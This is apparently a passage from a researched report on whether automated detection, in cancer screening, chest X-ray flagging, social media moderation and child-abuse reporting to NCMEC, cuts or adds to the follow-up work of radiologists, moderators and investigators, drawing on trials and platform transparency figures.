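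The same uncertainty affects the trial's main measure of accuracy. Gommers and colleagues report that screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Every cancer found at screening counts as a success in these percentages, whether or not it would ever have made the woman ill.

Results from Denmark are broadly similar. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, reading work fell by 33.5% and recalls by about 20.5%, while the number of cancers found rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 women. The study did not randomise women, so other changes may have contributed to these differences.

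When AI assists radiologists without replacing any of them, it can help them find more cancers, but it doesn't reduce the number of readings. Eisemann and colleagues studied a German programme that kept both readers. Radiologists there found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women with AI. Hernström and colleagues describe a Spanish study in which two radiologists read every mammogram with help from AI. On standard mammograms, detection rose from 5.7 to 8.1 cancers per 1,000 women, and recalls rose from 6.2% to 6.6%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in South Korea, where only one radiologist reads each mammogram, AI support raised detection by 13.8% without significantly changing the recall rate.

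### Why earlier software disappointed

Radiologists had tried software on mammograms long before MASAI. Conventional computer-aided detection (CAD) marked spots that might be cancer so that the radiologist could look at them again. This second look added a step, and each mammogram still needed as many readers as before.

Lång and colleagues conclude that the benefits of computer-aided detection (CAD) did not justify its use in screening. In one study they cite, by Fenton and colleagues, detection of *in situ* cancers rose by 34% after clinics introduced CAD, from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms, though this increase could have been due to chance. Detection of invasive cancers did not rise. Other studies found that CAD increased false positives and the associated costs.

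Newer software is more accurate, but the design of the Swedish trial probably also helped keep false positives down. The software showed marks only on mammograms with scores of 8 to 10, about 30% of the total, and radiologists were told to read each mammogram before turning the marks on. They could also see the overall score. The researchers hoped that a low score would make radiologists less inclined to recall healthy women and a high score would make them more careful.

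The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women the software scored in the highest 1%, although the researchers had told them to recall everyone in this group unless the finding was obviously a false positive. If they had recalled the whole group, there would have been about 400 more recalls, five times the actual increase in the trial.

Swedish radiologists still spent most of their reading time on mammograms that were very unlikely to show cancer. In the interim results, they read 30,464 mammograms with scores of 1 to 7 and found six cancers, about one per 5,000. As in the Norwegian study, letting the software clear these mammograms without a radiologist would save much more time but miss some cancers.

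### Flags that go straight to other doctors

In MASAI, specialists reviewed everything the software flagged before anyone contacted the patient. When software sends its findings directly to a doctor who is not a radiologist, more of its false alarms may lead to further tests.

A study at a German university hospital shows how many AI findings a radiologist can filter out. Kromrey, Steiner and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Spectrum*, ran AI software on the chest X-rays of 1,506 patients and asked two chest specialists to settle disagreements between the software and the original reports. The software marked nodules in 16.5% of patients. The specialists, who could see the software's results, accepted nodules in only 5.6%. Some of the marks were nipple shadows, catheters or blood vessels seen end-on, which a radiologist usually recognises.

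If a hospital X-rayed 1,000 such patients, the software would mark nodules in about 165, and the specialists would reject about 115 of these. At one minute per flag, they would spend less than three hours checking and could prevent about 115 CT scans. The actual number would be smaller because other doctors would not order a CT for every flag.

*Impact of AI-assisted CXR analysis in detecting incidental lung nodules* (Kwak, Kim and colleagues, 2024) examines how doctors at a South Korean hospital responded to AI flags. The study covered 40,191 outpatients who had a chest X-ray through clinics such as cardiology or gastroenterology, for reasons other than a suspected lung problem. The software added its findings to the image immediately, so the doctor could act without waiting for a radiologist. It flagged nodules in 4.4% of the patients. After excluding those with known lung disease, the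 researchers tracked what happened to 1,615 of the flagged patients.

Doctors referred 495 of them to a lung specialist, and 512 had a CT within three months. The scans led to these diagnoses:

| Result of the CT | Patients |
|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 36 |
| Nodule that needs monitoring | 141 |
| Active lung infection | 114 |
| Scar or other trace of an old illness | 75 |
| No nodule | 146 |

The hospital performed about 14 CT scans for each lung cancer it found. More than half of the patients scanned had something that needed treatment or monitoring, while 43% had only an old scar or no nodule. Those being monitored for a suspicious nodule may need several more scans. Of the 36 cancers found, 12 were at the earliest stage and 16 had already spread to other parts of the body.

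Kwak and colleagues had no comparison group, so they can't tell how many of these scans AI caused, since some patients would have had a CT for other reasons. The number of scans also depended on how seriously doctors took the flags. More than two-thirds of the flagged patients did not have a CT within three months, and nobody knows how many of them had cancer. If every flagged patient had gone for a CT, the hospital would have performed three times as many scans.

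An online experiment in Türkiye tested more directly how AI affects decisions to order a CT. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) showed 231 emergency doctors 20 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The doctors gave their own opinion on each X-ray, then saw the software's result and said whether they would order a CT. The share of responses that counted as ordering a CT rose from 8.1% to 26.7%.

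Part of this increase comes from the way the researchers asked about it. They first asked whether the patient had a collapsed lung and counted only the answer "not sure" as a CT order, so a doctor who was certain of the diagnosis but still wanted a CT had no way to say so. They then asked about a CT directly. The software marked nothing on X-rays from patients without a collapsed lung, so false alarms cannot explain why the rate of CT orders on those X-rays still rose by 5.7 percentage points.

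The software was also right about every X-ray in the experiment, and collapsed lungs are much rarer in a real emergency department. The experiment is more informative about cases that doctors overlook. When doctors had initially called an X-ray with a small collapsed lung clear, they changed 62% of their responses to ordering a CT. Those scans would be useful work, although the doctors were answering a survey and did not have to find a free scanner.

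### Flags that go straight to patients

A phone app can remove doctors from the first stage. In 2019 a large Dutch health insurer gave 2.2 million adults free access to an app that uses AI to assess photographs of moles and other skin marks. Smak Gregoor, Sangers and colleagues (2023), in *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection*, matched 18,960 users with 56,880 non-users and compared their insurance claims for skin care over the following year.

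App users had more skin lesions diagnosed, including many harmless ones. The commentary *AI-based skin cancer detection* attributes much of the additional care to the app's false positives. In earlier tests, the app's specificity was 70–78%, meaning it wrongly flagged 22 to 30 of every 100 harmless lesions. At that rate, even a modest number of healthy users can fill a dermatologist's appointments.

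According to the commentary, the app may also have widened access to care and found additional cancers and precancerous lesions at roughly the same cost per case as full-body skin examinations. In an American study, those examinations cost $2,346 per additional case. But people who download a skin cancer app may already be worried about a mole, and might have visited a doctor more often than other people even without the app. Matching on insurance records can't fully correct for that.

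The app differed from the Swedish screening programme in almost every way that affects workload. It did not replace a specialist's reading, people could use it whenever they liked, and no specialist checked its advice before users made an appointment.

### Findings that nobody was looking for

A scan often shows more than the doctor asked about. A CT of the lungs also includes the heart, the spine and part of the liver and kidneys. Doctors call an unexpected abnormality an *incidental finding*. Deliberately looking for such problems on a scan done for another reason is called *opportunistic screening*. AI software can do this without taking up a radiologist's time, for example by measuring bone density or calcium in the heart's arteries on every chest CT.

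Each additional check adds false positives. Suppose software looks for 29 abnormalities, as in LungIMPACT, and each check wrongly flags 1% of people who do not have that abnormality. If the errors are independent, about a quarter of people with none of these abnormalities will have at least one false flag. The hospital then has many more results to deal with from the same number of scans.

Lung cancer screening shows how much work incidental findings can create, although most of the evidence does not involve AI. *Pros and cons of reporting incidental findings in lung cancer screening* (Ledda, Milanese and colleagues, 2025) reports that between a fifth and a third of participants have an incidental finding that could matter clinically. Doctors then order more tests, most often an ultrasound. Incidental findings lead to a diagnosis of cancer outside the lungs in few participants, between about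 one in 2,000 and one in 200.

In a screening pilot in West London, doctors referred 163 of 1,542 participants to their GP because of an incidental finding. Referrals for heart and circulation problems led to a change in care in 38% of cases, compared with 13% for respiratory problems. Of the 159 people who had agreed to see their GP, only 91 went. The missed appointments kept the workload down, but some of the patients who missed them may have needed treatment.

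Estimates of the cost vary widely, partly because studies count different things. Ledda and colleagues cite one study in which evaluating and treating incidental findings made up 46.2% of what insurers paid for each patient's lung screening. The estimate was $12.67 per participant in an Italian trial that counted only follow-up scans, and £5.69 in the West London pilot. Even a small cost per person can put pressure on a particular service. If a national programme screened a million people and referred them at the West London rate, GPs would receive about 106,000 referrals.

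AI could also reduce this work. Ledda and colleagues suggest that better software might help doctors identify the findings that matter and avoid unnecessary tests. They recommend that radiologists report only findings that call for action, and keep the report very short when an old finding has not changed. Software that flags every abnormality it can detect would go against this recommendation.

### Useful and wasted work

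More follow-up can be a good result, because screening is meant to find people who need care. The fairest test is how many of the additional people followed up need it. In MASAI, 30.5% of the women recalled in the AI group had cancer. But that group had 83 more recalls and 76 more cancers than the other group, so cancers accounted for nearly all of the net increase in recalls. The exact split is uncertain, since the results are also consistent with about 70 fewer false positives in the AI group or about 85 more.

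Some additional findings are real but not clearly useful. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for growths called adenomas, a few of which would eventually become cancer. In a trial described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, AI assistance raised the share of patients with at least one detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. The gain was mostly in adenomas smaller than 10 millimetres. Doctors generally remove the adenomas they find and send the tissue to a laboratory, so detecting more of them creates more work for both doctors and pathologists. That work would be justified if fewer patients later developed bowel cancer, but the trial did not measure this.

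LungIMPACT varied only the order in which people read the X-rays. The evidence on other features of the workflow comes from comparing studies that also differed in many other ways, but it suggests that the most important are whether AI removes a reading and whether the list of patients is fixed. Radiologists' work fell substantially only where AI removed a reading they would otherwise have done. A fixed list of patients helped preserve that reduction, whereas the Dutch app was open to anyone with the right insurance who was worried about a mole.

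The amount of follow-up work also depends on who sees the flag first. A radiologist with the patient's earlier scans can often dismiss a false alarm in under a minute, as the Scottish breast-screening reviewers did. A cardiologist or a patient usually can't, and may ask for a scan or an appointment to be safe. Checking flags centrally takes some specialist time, but it can prevent much more work later.

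The threshold for flagging a nodule affects the amount of both useful and unnecessary follow-up. The Korean hospital's software flagged any nodule with a score of at least 15%. Patients with lung cancer had an average score of 57%, compared with 29% for those whose CT showed no nodule. A higher threshold would therefore have prevented many unnecessary scans, but because the scores overlapped, the software would probably also have missed some cancers.

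Hospitals may also decide that more expert work is worthwhile. Woznitza and colleagues suggest that every AI flag on a chest X-ray could prompt an immediate human review, followed by further tests if the reviewer confirms the finding. This might speed up diagnosis, which prioritisation alone did not. Hospitals would need someone available to read flagged X-rays while patients are still in the department, and enough free scanners to avoid the usual 15-day wait for a chest CT.

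## Does automated detection reduce the work of content moderators?

In most of the medical studies, a doctor still decided what to do about a flagged image. On social media, software often deletes a post itself, and nobody reviews the decision unless the user complains. Automated detection can therefore greatly reduce the work of moderators, the people who judge whether posts break a platform's rules, but they still have to deal with some of its mistakes when users appeal.

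The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes content moderation easier to study than most uses of AI. Large platforms must regularly publish how much content they remove in the EU, how much of it is removed automatically, how many users complain and how many moderators work in each EU language.

### How a post reaches a moderator

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes how the company divides moderation between software and people. Some software limits how fast an account can act, which stops bots, and some looks for copies of material Meta has already banned. AI classifiers then estimate how likely a new post is to break a rule. If the estimate is high enough, the software removes the post or shows it to fewer people. It sends less certain cases to moderators, starting with those that look most harmful or are spreading fastest.

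Posts with low scores stay up unless a user reports them, and a report can also send a post to a moderator. The author can appeal a removal, and a user who reported a post can appeal a decision to leave it up.

One post can go through many of these steps. *Platforms on the hook?* (Vargas Penagos, 2025) describes a 2023 news video in which a Pakistani politician called for public officials, including himself, to be hanged. Meta's software flagged it 45 times. Two moderators disagreed about it, and a team of policy experts then decided that it broke no rule. Meta referred the case to its Oversight Board, an outside panel that rules on difficult cases, and the board agreed with the experts. A count of removals would leave out all this work because the video stayed up.

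### Moving the thresholds

Suppose a classifier scores every post from 0 to 100, and these are the day's results for posts above 50:

| Score | Posts | Posts that break the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 95–100 | 10,000 | 9,800 |
| 80–95 | 9,000 | 7,100 |
| 50–80 | 20,000 | 6,000 |

At first, the platform automatically removes every post scoring above 95 and sends those scoring between 50 and 95 to moderators, who take 20 seconds per post and are always right. Users appeal one in ten correct removals and half of the wrong ones. A moderator spends a minute on each appeal.

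The platform could save work by lowering the threshold for automatic removal from 95 to 80. Or it could keep that threshold and stop sending moderators posts that score below 80. Suppose users then report 4,000 of the 20,000 posts that moderators no longer get, and half of the reported posts break the rules.

| Per day | Starting point | Automatic removal from 80 | Human review only from 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
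| Posts removed automatically | 10,000 | 19,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrongful removals | 200 | 2,100 | 200 |
| Posts and user reports for moderators | 29,000 | 20,000 | 13,000 |
| Appeals | 2,390 | 3,340 | 1,990 |
| Moderators' hours | 201 | 167 | 105 |
| Rule-breaking posts above 50 left up | 0 | 0 | 4,000 |

Removing more posts automatically saves 50 hours of first reviews but adds 16 hours of appeals, which cancels about a third of the saving. Wrongful removals rise tenfold, and half of them stand because the users never appeal. Reviewing fewer posts saves far more time but leaves up 4,000 posts that break the rules. With either change, a company could truthfully say that AI had reduced its moderators' workload.

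A better classifier could save moderators time without causing the platform to make more mistakes. If it scored all 7,100 rule-breaking posts in the middle band above 95 and the 1,900 harmless ones below 50, moderators would have 9,000 fewer posts to review. To tell what has happened at a real platform, we therefore need to know how many errors it makes and what it leaves up, as well as how many moderators it employs.

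Software can also make many errors at once. In late 2025 a bug more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals for what the company called a very brief period, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Moderators' errors are spread across thousands of people, but a faulty program can repeat one mistake on every similar post and send a burst of appeals to a queue staffed for a normal week.

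### What Facebook reports

In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million pieces of ordinary (not advertising) content in the EU. Software made 81% of these removals. Almost half were spam, however, and without spam the automated share was 66%. It also varied a great deal between the other categories:

| Reason for removal | Removals | Automated | Complaints by users | Restored, as a share of complaints |
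|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 389,000 | 27% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 396,000 | 55% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 312,000 | 17% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% | 197,000 | 12% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% | 120,000 | 16% |
| All reasons | 23.8 million | 81% | 2.25 million | 35% |

Spam creates little further work, since fewer than 4% of removals lead to a complaint, presumably because many spammers are bots or people who expect to lose their posts. Bullying creates a lot of work for moderators, both in removing posts and in handling complaints. They make most of the removals themselves, probably because an insult between friends looks much like abuse, and almost a quarter of removals lead to a complaint. Nudity has the highest reversal rate in the table. Software handles nearly all of it,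 and the number of posts Facebook restored was more than half the number users complained about.

These percentages are approximate because some complaints and restorations concern removals from earlier months. A restoration also doesn't always mean that the removal was a mistake. Meta measures accuracy by the share of automated actions that it later reversed, which was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. For ordinary content on Facebook, the share ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, and was over 20% in Italian and Spanish. The combined figure is probably so much lower because it also covers other actions, such as account closures. Software closed 105 million Facebook accounts in the same six months.

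Moderators also handle requests to remove more content. Users complained 1.9 million times that Facebook had left up something they had reported, and Facebook then removed about 190,000 items. It also received 654,000 formal notices that content was illegal. Meta stated that people process all such notices except repeats, which get the same decision as the original. Only about a fifth of the notices led to a removal or a block.

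Facebook and Instagram had 7,932 moderators for the EU's official languages in that period. Social Media Today, a trade news site, reported that the number had dropped to about 7,700 by March 2026 and 5,900 by August. These figures include work on posts from outside Europe, because about two-thirds of the 7,932 worked in Spanish or Portuguese, and Meta's teams for those languages also cover other parts of the world.

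### What TikTok reports

TikTok cut its EU moderators earlier and by more. It had 6,354 in the first half of 2024 (Kroet, 2024, *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*) and 5,807 that December (Mobile Marketing Reads, *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth*). The latest figure, for the first half of 2026, is 3,738 (Social Media Today), which is 41% below the 2024 peak but 64 more than six months earlier.

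TikTok's EU audience grew from roughly 136 million in September 2023 to 189 million. The number of users per moderator rose from about 22,000 in late 2023 to 51,000 in 2026.

ICT Frame's *TikTok Q2 2025 Enforcement Report*, Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* and IT-Online give worldwide figures that show how much of TikTok's moderation decision-making has moved to software.

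| Videos, worldwide | April–June 2025 | October–December 2025 | January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 189.6 million | 175.3 million | 184.0 million |
| Removed by automation | 164.0 million | 152.6 million | 178.0 million |
| Other removals | 25.6 million | 22.7 million | 6.0 million |
| Reinstated after further review | 7.5 million | 8.4 million | 8.8 million |

Removals that involved a person fell by almost three-quarters between the last two columns. Such a sudden drop could partly reflect a change in what TikTok counts as automated, since the automated share in the EU barely moved over a similar period, from 93.8% to 94.1%. If the drop is real, TikTok now reinstates more videos than its moderators take down. Reinstatements rose by 19% from the first column to the last while total removals fell slightly, so there seems to be more work in correcting decisions and less in making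 them. TikTok does not publish how many reinstatements were decided by a person.

The EU totals are hard to compare over time. TikTok removed 27.8 million items in the first half of 2025, according to TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025), and 112 million in the second half, but the later total includes comments for the first time, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. TikTok's stated accuracy rates, 99.2% and later 97.6%, are also hard to compare because the first describes its moderation systems in general and the second only automated decisions.

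### The work that platforms do not count

Transparency reports include the number of decisions that change something, such as removing a post, closing an account or restoring a post. They normally omit the number of posts that moderators reviewed and left alone. We can roughly estimate how much this omission matters by combining Facebook's figures with the pace of moderators in India, who review about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift.

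In the first half of 2025, Facebook made about 12.6 million non-automated removals and account closures in the EU, including those for Marketplace listings. It also received about 9 million complaints and 654,000 notices. Even if people handled all 22 million cases, at 1,500 cases a shift they would need fewer than 15,000 shifts, or about 125 people working for six months. But Facebook and Instagram had 2,733 moderators for EU languages other than Spanish and Portuguese.

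Instagram, advertisements and slower cases account for some of the difference, but the gap is so wide that moderators must spend much of their time on work the reports leave out, probably including reviews of a very large number of posts that they leave up. The number of removals by people is therefore a poor guide to how much reviewing people do.

Platforms also rarely publish how many cases are waiting or how long each review takes. Social Media Today reported an exception for hate speech on TikTok, where users' reports of illegal content waited a median of about three hours. In the second half of 2025, TikTok received 56,549 of these reports, concerning 30,128 different items. If one decision settles all the reports about an item, moderators had to make only a little over half as many decisions as there were reports.

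The EU's public database of individual moderation decisions doesn't fill these gaps. *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) found that the database has no information on language and that platforms fill it in inconsistently. The study also found that more automation is associated with faster decisions. Without language data, nobody can use the database to check whether users of smaller languages wait longer for a moderator.

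### What the work is like

*Judgement call* (University of Queensland, 2025) summarises a study by Tania Chatterjee of Indian moderators who worked at a pace of 1,500 items a shift. They reviewed posts from the Americas, Europe and the Middle East that software or users had flagged. They had 15 to 20 seconds to judge each post under long and often confidential guidelines.

Chatterjee watched moderators' screens and saw that they took the quick cases first and left the complicated ones waiting. On some platforms, removing a post took two steps and making it less visible took four, so moderators were more likely to remove it. They also relied on tools that pick out banned words, because this was faster than judging the posts themselves. More automated flags would not help moderators like these catch difficult violations, since they already lack the time to judge the flags they get. Some of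 their hurried removals are also likely to come back as appeals.

In September 2025 Bloomberg published interviews with 13 moderators, which also appeared as The Star's *AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job*. All but one said their AI tools made their jobs harder. A moderator of African TikTok videos, who used the name Kevin, estimated that the software was wrong up to 70% of the time. It once flagged a car's fuel gauge when the problem was the speedometer, which read 200 kilometres an hour. Kevin corrects each error and adds detailed labels. At 19 seconds per video, spending five extra seconds on 70% of videos would increase the work by 18%.

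Zhanerke Kadenova, who works for a contractor in Kazakhstan, said that the AI's suggestions were wrong about 80% of the time and that "we don't even look at them." Ignoring the suggestions takes no time, but it means the tool doesn't save any. Michael Nkoko, a former moderator for a Meta contractor, described a surge of appeals against nonsensical removals. Nkoko had to handle these appeals while meeting the same daily quota as before.

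Thirteen moderators are too few to represent a workforce of many thousands, and these thirteen had reason to fear that the software would take their jobs. Platforms have also introduced better models since the interviews. But the moderators described labeling videos to train the software, work that removal statistics don't count. Kevin's colleagues often had to label the same video, answering questions such as whether a hand came down at a certain speed. Several moderators expected this work to end once the AI had learned enough from it.

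Checking the software afterwards need not take many people either. Meta tests a new system by comparing its decisions with those of moderators, then audits random samples. The number of decisions needed to measure an error rate hardly depends on how many posts the system handles. A sample of 400 gives a result within about five percentage points whether the software decides a million cases or a billion. Auditing 400 decisions for each of 14 kinds of violation in each of 24 languages would take 134,400 reviews, or about 90 shifts at the Indian pace. Careful audits would take several times longer, but the work would grow with the number of languages and rules, not the number of posts.

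Automation has also spared moderators some of the worst material. TikTok told Bloomberg that its moderators removed 60% fewer shocking or graphic videos after software took on more of them. The company says its moderators now focus on rarer cases that depend on context. If so, each case should take longer, and a quota based on 19 seconds would become even harder to meet.

### Did platforms need less review or choose to do less?

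Meta reduced its automated enforcement in January 2025. It had estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 were mistakes, excluding large spam attacks. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company kept searching for illegal and very harmful content but relied more on users to report the rest. It switched off some classifiers, raised the thresholds of others, and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal.

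The last of these measures adds work per removal, but the others reduce the number of cases. Removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million a year later, and those for bullying fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million, according to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Meta also reported fewer appeals and restorations, and said that mistakes in the United States halved within months. This is like raising both thresholds in the earlier example.

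The Danish report *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* cites a 2026 study by the organisation Digitalt Ansvar, which found that Meta reduced moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025 because of its new policies and approach.

Meta's defence is that users saw little more harmful content as a result. It estimates *prevalence*, the share of content views that go to posts that break its rules, and says that this stayed about the same for most kinds of violation. If so, much of the earlier enforcement achieved little. But the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% at the end of 2024 to 0.20–0.21% by mid-2026. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes a rise in spring 2025 to the changes themselves, while Meta has blamed later increases on different labelling by its reviewers and on events in the news. Prevalence also depends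 on the rules, so harmful posts that Meta no longer bans don't count towards it.

The evidence that moderators became less necessary is better for 2026, when Meta began to give more decisions to large language models. In early 2025, it was already using them to clear posts that were very likely harmless from moderators' queues. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) announced a transition over several years to newer models "requiring less human review". In early tests described in Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), one system found more than twice as many posts offering sex as human reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Another stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, none of which any review team had caught.

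Meta announced at the same time that it would rely less on the outside firms that supply many of its moderators, as Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported. The fall from 7,700 moderators to 5,900 followed within months. By Meta's own measure, accuracy did not decline. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* put the share of removals that were correct at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram in mid-2026, compared with at least 90% and 87% in the third quarter of 2025. The prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell by about a third, which Meta credits to language models.

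Some of the fall in that last figure could come from a change in method, because Meta had said in March that its next reports would use AI to help measure prevalence. An outside audit of posts that the software had left up would be more convincing.

Meta's decision to review less probably explains most of the drop in enforcement in 2025, while better software probably explains more of the drop in staff in 2026. These causes are hard to separate, because Telus, a Meta contractor, cut more than 2,000 jobs in Barcelona in April 2025, so the figure of 7,932 moderators may already reflect the January decision.

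TikTok looks more like a case of software taking over. It removed more content in the EU in early 2025 than in late 2024, with fewer moderators, and reported no retreat like Meta's. Social Media Today noted that the automated share of TikTok's removals in the mental and behavioural health category rose from 49% in 2023 to 90% in 2025. But TikTok told Bloomberg that it was concentrating moderation in fewer locations, so some of the work that left Europe may have gone to people elsewhere. X halved its EU moderators to 1,486 after Elon Musk bought the company and cut back moderation generally, so its figures are weak evidence about AI's effect.

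None of these companies shows the increase in human review that the Jevons argument predicts. Their software already screened nearly everything, so few unchecked posts remained. The volume of posts keeps growing, partly because of generative AI, but the software can handle far more posts without sending more cases to moderators if the platform raises its thresholds. Roblox, a gaming platform, says that checking its text and audio by hand would take hundreds of thousands of moderators. Nobody would have hired that many, so most automated decisions replaced no human work.

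### The right to complain

The EU's Digital Services Act has no specific rules on staffing and allows automated moderation, as Virkkunen (2025) confirmed in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*. But the Act limits automation when users complain about a decision. Article 20 gives them at least six months to do so, and platforms must decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and not solely by automated means.

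Vargas Penagos reviews the reasons for involving people. Software does worse on material unlike its training data and can reproduce prejudices in that data. A person can also explain a decision and notice when a system is failing. Legal scholars disagree about which of these reasons matter, and some argue that adding people just to have someone to blame would be pointless, because the DSA already makes the company responsible.

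Users filed 165 million complaints about moderation decisions in the DSA's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of those decisions, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). On a personal blog, Maynard calculated from the official data that the largest platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints they resolved in the second half of 2025. TikTok, Meta and Google account for most of these complaints. All the figures rely on data the companies reported themselves.

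The amount of work this creates depends on how thoroughly a person has to review each complaint. At 20 seconds each, about 260 full-time moderators could handle 45.3 million complaints in six months. At five minutes each, it would take about 3,900, more than TikTok's entire EU moderation staff. The law sets no minimum time. A moderator who accepts the software's recommendation after a glance might satisfy the law's wording, but would be reviewing the complaint in name only.

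Facebook and Instagram decide complaints in a median of 0.9 hours, while Facebook takes a median of 9.2 hours to act on notices of illegal content. People process those notices. The quicker decisions on complaints could mean that software does most of the work, or that Meta gives complaints priority. KPMG, an accounting firm, compared the audits that the DSA requires and found that auditors gave the most negative opinions on duties related to content moderation. It named complaint handling among the main problems.

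Meta says people will still make the final decision on appeals against account closures and decide when to inform the police. The appeals alone could keep many moderators busy. In the first half of 2025, Facebook users in the EU filed 3.8 million complaints about account closures, and the company restored about 860,000 accounts.

Users who lose a complaint can take it to an independent dispute body under Article 21, but the platform does not have to follow the ruling. These bodies have received very few cases so far. TikTok (2025) reported 173 disputes in the second half of 2024, of which the bodies closed 59. In the first half of 2025, the bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of closed cases. Facebook received 491 rulings in that period, 295 of them against it, and said that it had implemented 32%.

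The caseload is growing quickly from this low base. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body that covers six platforms, saw eligible disputes increase more than sixfold between December 2024 and August 2025, according to Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. Platforms rejected about 27.6 million complaints in the second half of 2025. If one in a hundred of those complaints had gone to a dispute body, the bodies would have received 276,000 cases, about 150 times as many as they reviewed in the first half of that year. Platforms must tell users about this option, so the number of cases will depend partly on how clearly they do so.

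## What happens when automated reports reach child-abuse investigators?

When a platform's software detects suspected child sexual abuse, people outside the company do most of the work that follows. In the United States, these are the police and the staff of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private nonprofit. By contrast, a platform's own moderators handle most complaints about wrongly deleted posts.

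### From the platform to the police

A company that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service must report it to NCMEC's CyberTipline. In *Testimony of Staca Shehan*, Shehan (2026) told the Senate on NCMEC's behalf that the law doesn't require companies to look for such material or to include useful details in their reports. NCMEC tries to work out where the offence took place and makes the report available to police there. In the United States, most reports go to one of several dozen regional Internet Crimes Against Children task forces. A task force can investigate, hand the case to local police or close it.

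NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports in 2025. Companies submitted all but about 170,000 of them. About 77% concerned users outside the United States, and 1.9 million concerned a particular US state. If 60 task forces shared those 1.9 million equally, each would get about 87 a day. NCMEC marked 53,000 of all the reports as urgent, or about one in 400.

The amount of police work depends heavily on what the reports contain. If officers could close each of the 1.9 million reports in five minutes, the work would take about 158,000 hours, or roughly 100 people working full time. If each report took an hour, the work would require almost 1,200 people. National figures on task-force staffing and backlogs are scarce, so it is hard to say how close the task forces are to capacity. A bill in the U.S. Congress, S. 539, would require an estimate of the resources each task force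 needs.

A 2024 study based on interviews with 66 people at platforms, NCMEC, police forces and civil society groups found that officers were overwhelmed. But according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's summary of the study, *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, the number of reports is a smaller problem than the difficulty of ranking them. For example, two reports may each describe a person who uploaded a single image. An officer can't tell from the reports which to investigate first, even though one leads nowhere and the other uncovers a child whom the uploader is still abusing.

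### Who pays for a doubtful report?

NCMEC and the police pay for most of the review that a platform's software creates, unlike in the earlier example, where the bank pays for it. Volunteers who maintain free software similarly have to review automated bug reports sent by strangers.

Suppose a platform spends 10 cents to send a report and the police spend $20 to review it. If the platform considers only its own costs, it will report a case when the chance that the case is real, multiplied by what the platform would lose by not reporting a real case, is more than 10 cents. If the platform also had to pay for the review, that product would have to exceed $20.10, so the minimum chance needed for a report would be about 200 times as high.

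Some of this extra reporting may be worthwhile. When a platform fails to report a real case, it risks a fine and bad publicity, but a child may suffer further abuse. If the harm to the child is 200 times as great as the platform's loss, the platform's threshold is about right. But $20 understates the cost of a false report to an overloaded task force, because reviewing it delays the officer in reaching a real one.

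The law also encourages companies to report when in doubt, because a company faces a fine for knowingly failing to report a case but generally not for sending a vague or mistaken report. Politicians may treat fewer reports as a sign of neglect. In a letter published by Capitol Releases, senators complained of "a notable drop in reports" from several platforms.

The companies' responses to complaints are consistent with these incentives. NCMEC told TikTok that the company routinely reported content unrelated to child exploitation, which disrupted the work of NCMEC staff and police. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), TikTok replied that it was working on other priorities and could not say when it would fix the problem.

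### A million reports from Amazon

Amazon scanned billions of items from the public web before using them to train its AI models. In 2025 it removed 1,098,047 items as possible abuse material and reported them to NCMEC, making up about 5% of all the reports NCMEC received that year. People at Amazon later reviewed the items and confirmed only 4,376 of them, or about 0.4%. The company retracted the rest of the reports.

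The scanner used hashing, which compares each file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse material, rather than an advanced AI system making difficult judgments. Exact matches are rarely wrong, so Amazon was probably accepting loose ones. NewsX's *How Did Amazon Detect So Much Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that the company admitted it over-reported to avoid missing anything.

The reports also lacked the details police would need to find a suspect or a victim. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data* (2026) quotes an NCMEC official, McNulty, calling them "inactionable". Amazon said it had warned NCMEC about this when it set up the reporting channel in 2024, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*.

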